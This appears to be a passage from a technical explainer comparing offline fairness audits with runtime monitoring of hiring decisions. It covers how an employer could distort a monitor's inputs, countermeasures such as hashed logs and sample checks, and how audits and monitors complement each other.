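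An employer can avoid producing evidence for an audit. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help someone bring one. Some employers may therefore have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Others replace last year's report with the new one at the same web address, so nobody can compare the two unless they saved a copy.

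The New York law already requires that an auditor have no financial stake in the company. To be independent, the auditor also has to choose the period audited, confirm that the audited version is the one in use, and be free to publish a bad result. ProPublica was independent in this sense because it obtained the scores through a public records request, but it had no access to the software. Auditors hired by a company may have access to the software but lack independence if the company decides what they can examine and publish.

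### Gaming a monitor

A monitored company can't choose a good month, but it can change what the monitor reads. Suppose it hires 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 350 of 1,000 from group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. There are several ways to get below a threshold of 0.1:

| What the company does with 200 rejected applicants from group B | Reported rate, group A | Reported rate, group B | Gap |
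|---|---|---|---|
| Reports them correctly | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Withholds the rejections | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Labels them as group A | 42% | 44% | 2 points |

The company can withhold a rejection without falsifying anything by never answering the applicant, so that no decision exists to report. Labelling the 200 people "not stated" would work less well, because the hiring specification would create a new group with a hiring rate of zero and raise an alarm.

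To avoid missing decisions, the company can record every application on arrival, before anyone knows the result. A per-applicant stream with a 60-day clock, like the calendar in the COMPAS specification, can then count the applications still open. To make later changes detectable, the company can publish a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the log. Neither measure detects a label that was false when it was first recorded, so somebody also has to ask a random sample of applicants whether their labels are correct.

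A monitor's independence depends mainly on who produces the events, who sets the threshold and prior, and who receives the alarms. If the organisation being monitored controls all three, the monitor is useful internally but provides weak evidence for anyone else. An outside body can take over the settings and alarms fairly easily. Taking over the events is harder because they nearly always come from the organisation itself. Even the EU's public database of moderation decisions consists of the platforms' own reports.

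### Where the two methods meet

Monitoring and offline audits differ partly in timing, because RTLola can run the same specification on a live feed or a stored log. In their COMPAS experiment, Baumeister and colleagues analyzed old records offline in a way that imitated a live monitor.

Turning the earlier hiring specification into a check of the impact ratio takes two changes. The writer replaces the 30-day window with `365d` and uses this trigger:

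```
trigger lowest < 0.8 * highest "Impact ratio below 0.8"
```

Multiplying by 0.8 avoids a division by zero when nobody has been hired. Evaluating this once, on 31 December, gives the impact ratio that a yearly audit would report for these groups. It becomes a monitor with a one-year window if it is evaluated every midnight, but it would react to a new gap as slowly as any other one-year average.

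Audits can also become more frequent, and a monthly audit is close to a monitor that runs once a month. Like a monitor, it repeats a test, which raises the chance of at least one false finding. If each audit tests a fair system at the 5% level on fresh data, that chance is 46% over twelve months.

An audit suits questions that need information missing from the event feed, such as why a gap exists, whether the software would treat a person differently if only their group changed, and whether a hostile advert kept people from applying. It also suits questions that nobody thought of beforehand, because a monitor computes only what its specification defines. Before a system goes live, an audit with test data is the only option, since there are no decisions to monitor.

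A monitor is better than an offline audit for answering questions about change, such as whether a new version treats a group worse, when a gap began, or whether the feed has stopped. It is also better for checking a condition that must hold all year, such as a limit a regulator imposed after an earlier violation.

Monitoring and offline audits work better together. An audit can supply the base rates for the prior, the group sizes for the window, and a list of subgroups that need their own instances. ProPublica's check of 400 random matches is a good model for testing whether a monitor's feed is correct. The monitor can show the auditor which weeks and versions to examine, and an alarm can prompt an audit outside the yearly schedule.

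Comparing the monitor's results with an offline audit can also expose manipulation. If the auditor reports that the company selected 45% of group B in March and the monitor's log shows 35%, somebody has hand-picked the audit's records or changed the log. Matching figures are weaker evidence of honest records, because both may come from the same false log. The auditor should therefore take at least some cases from other sources, such as the payroll or the letters that applicants received.
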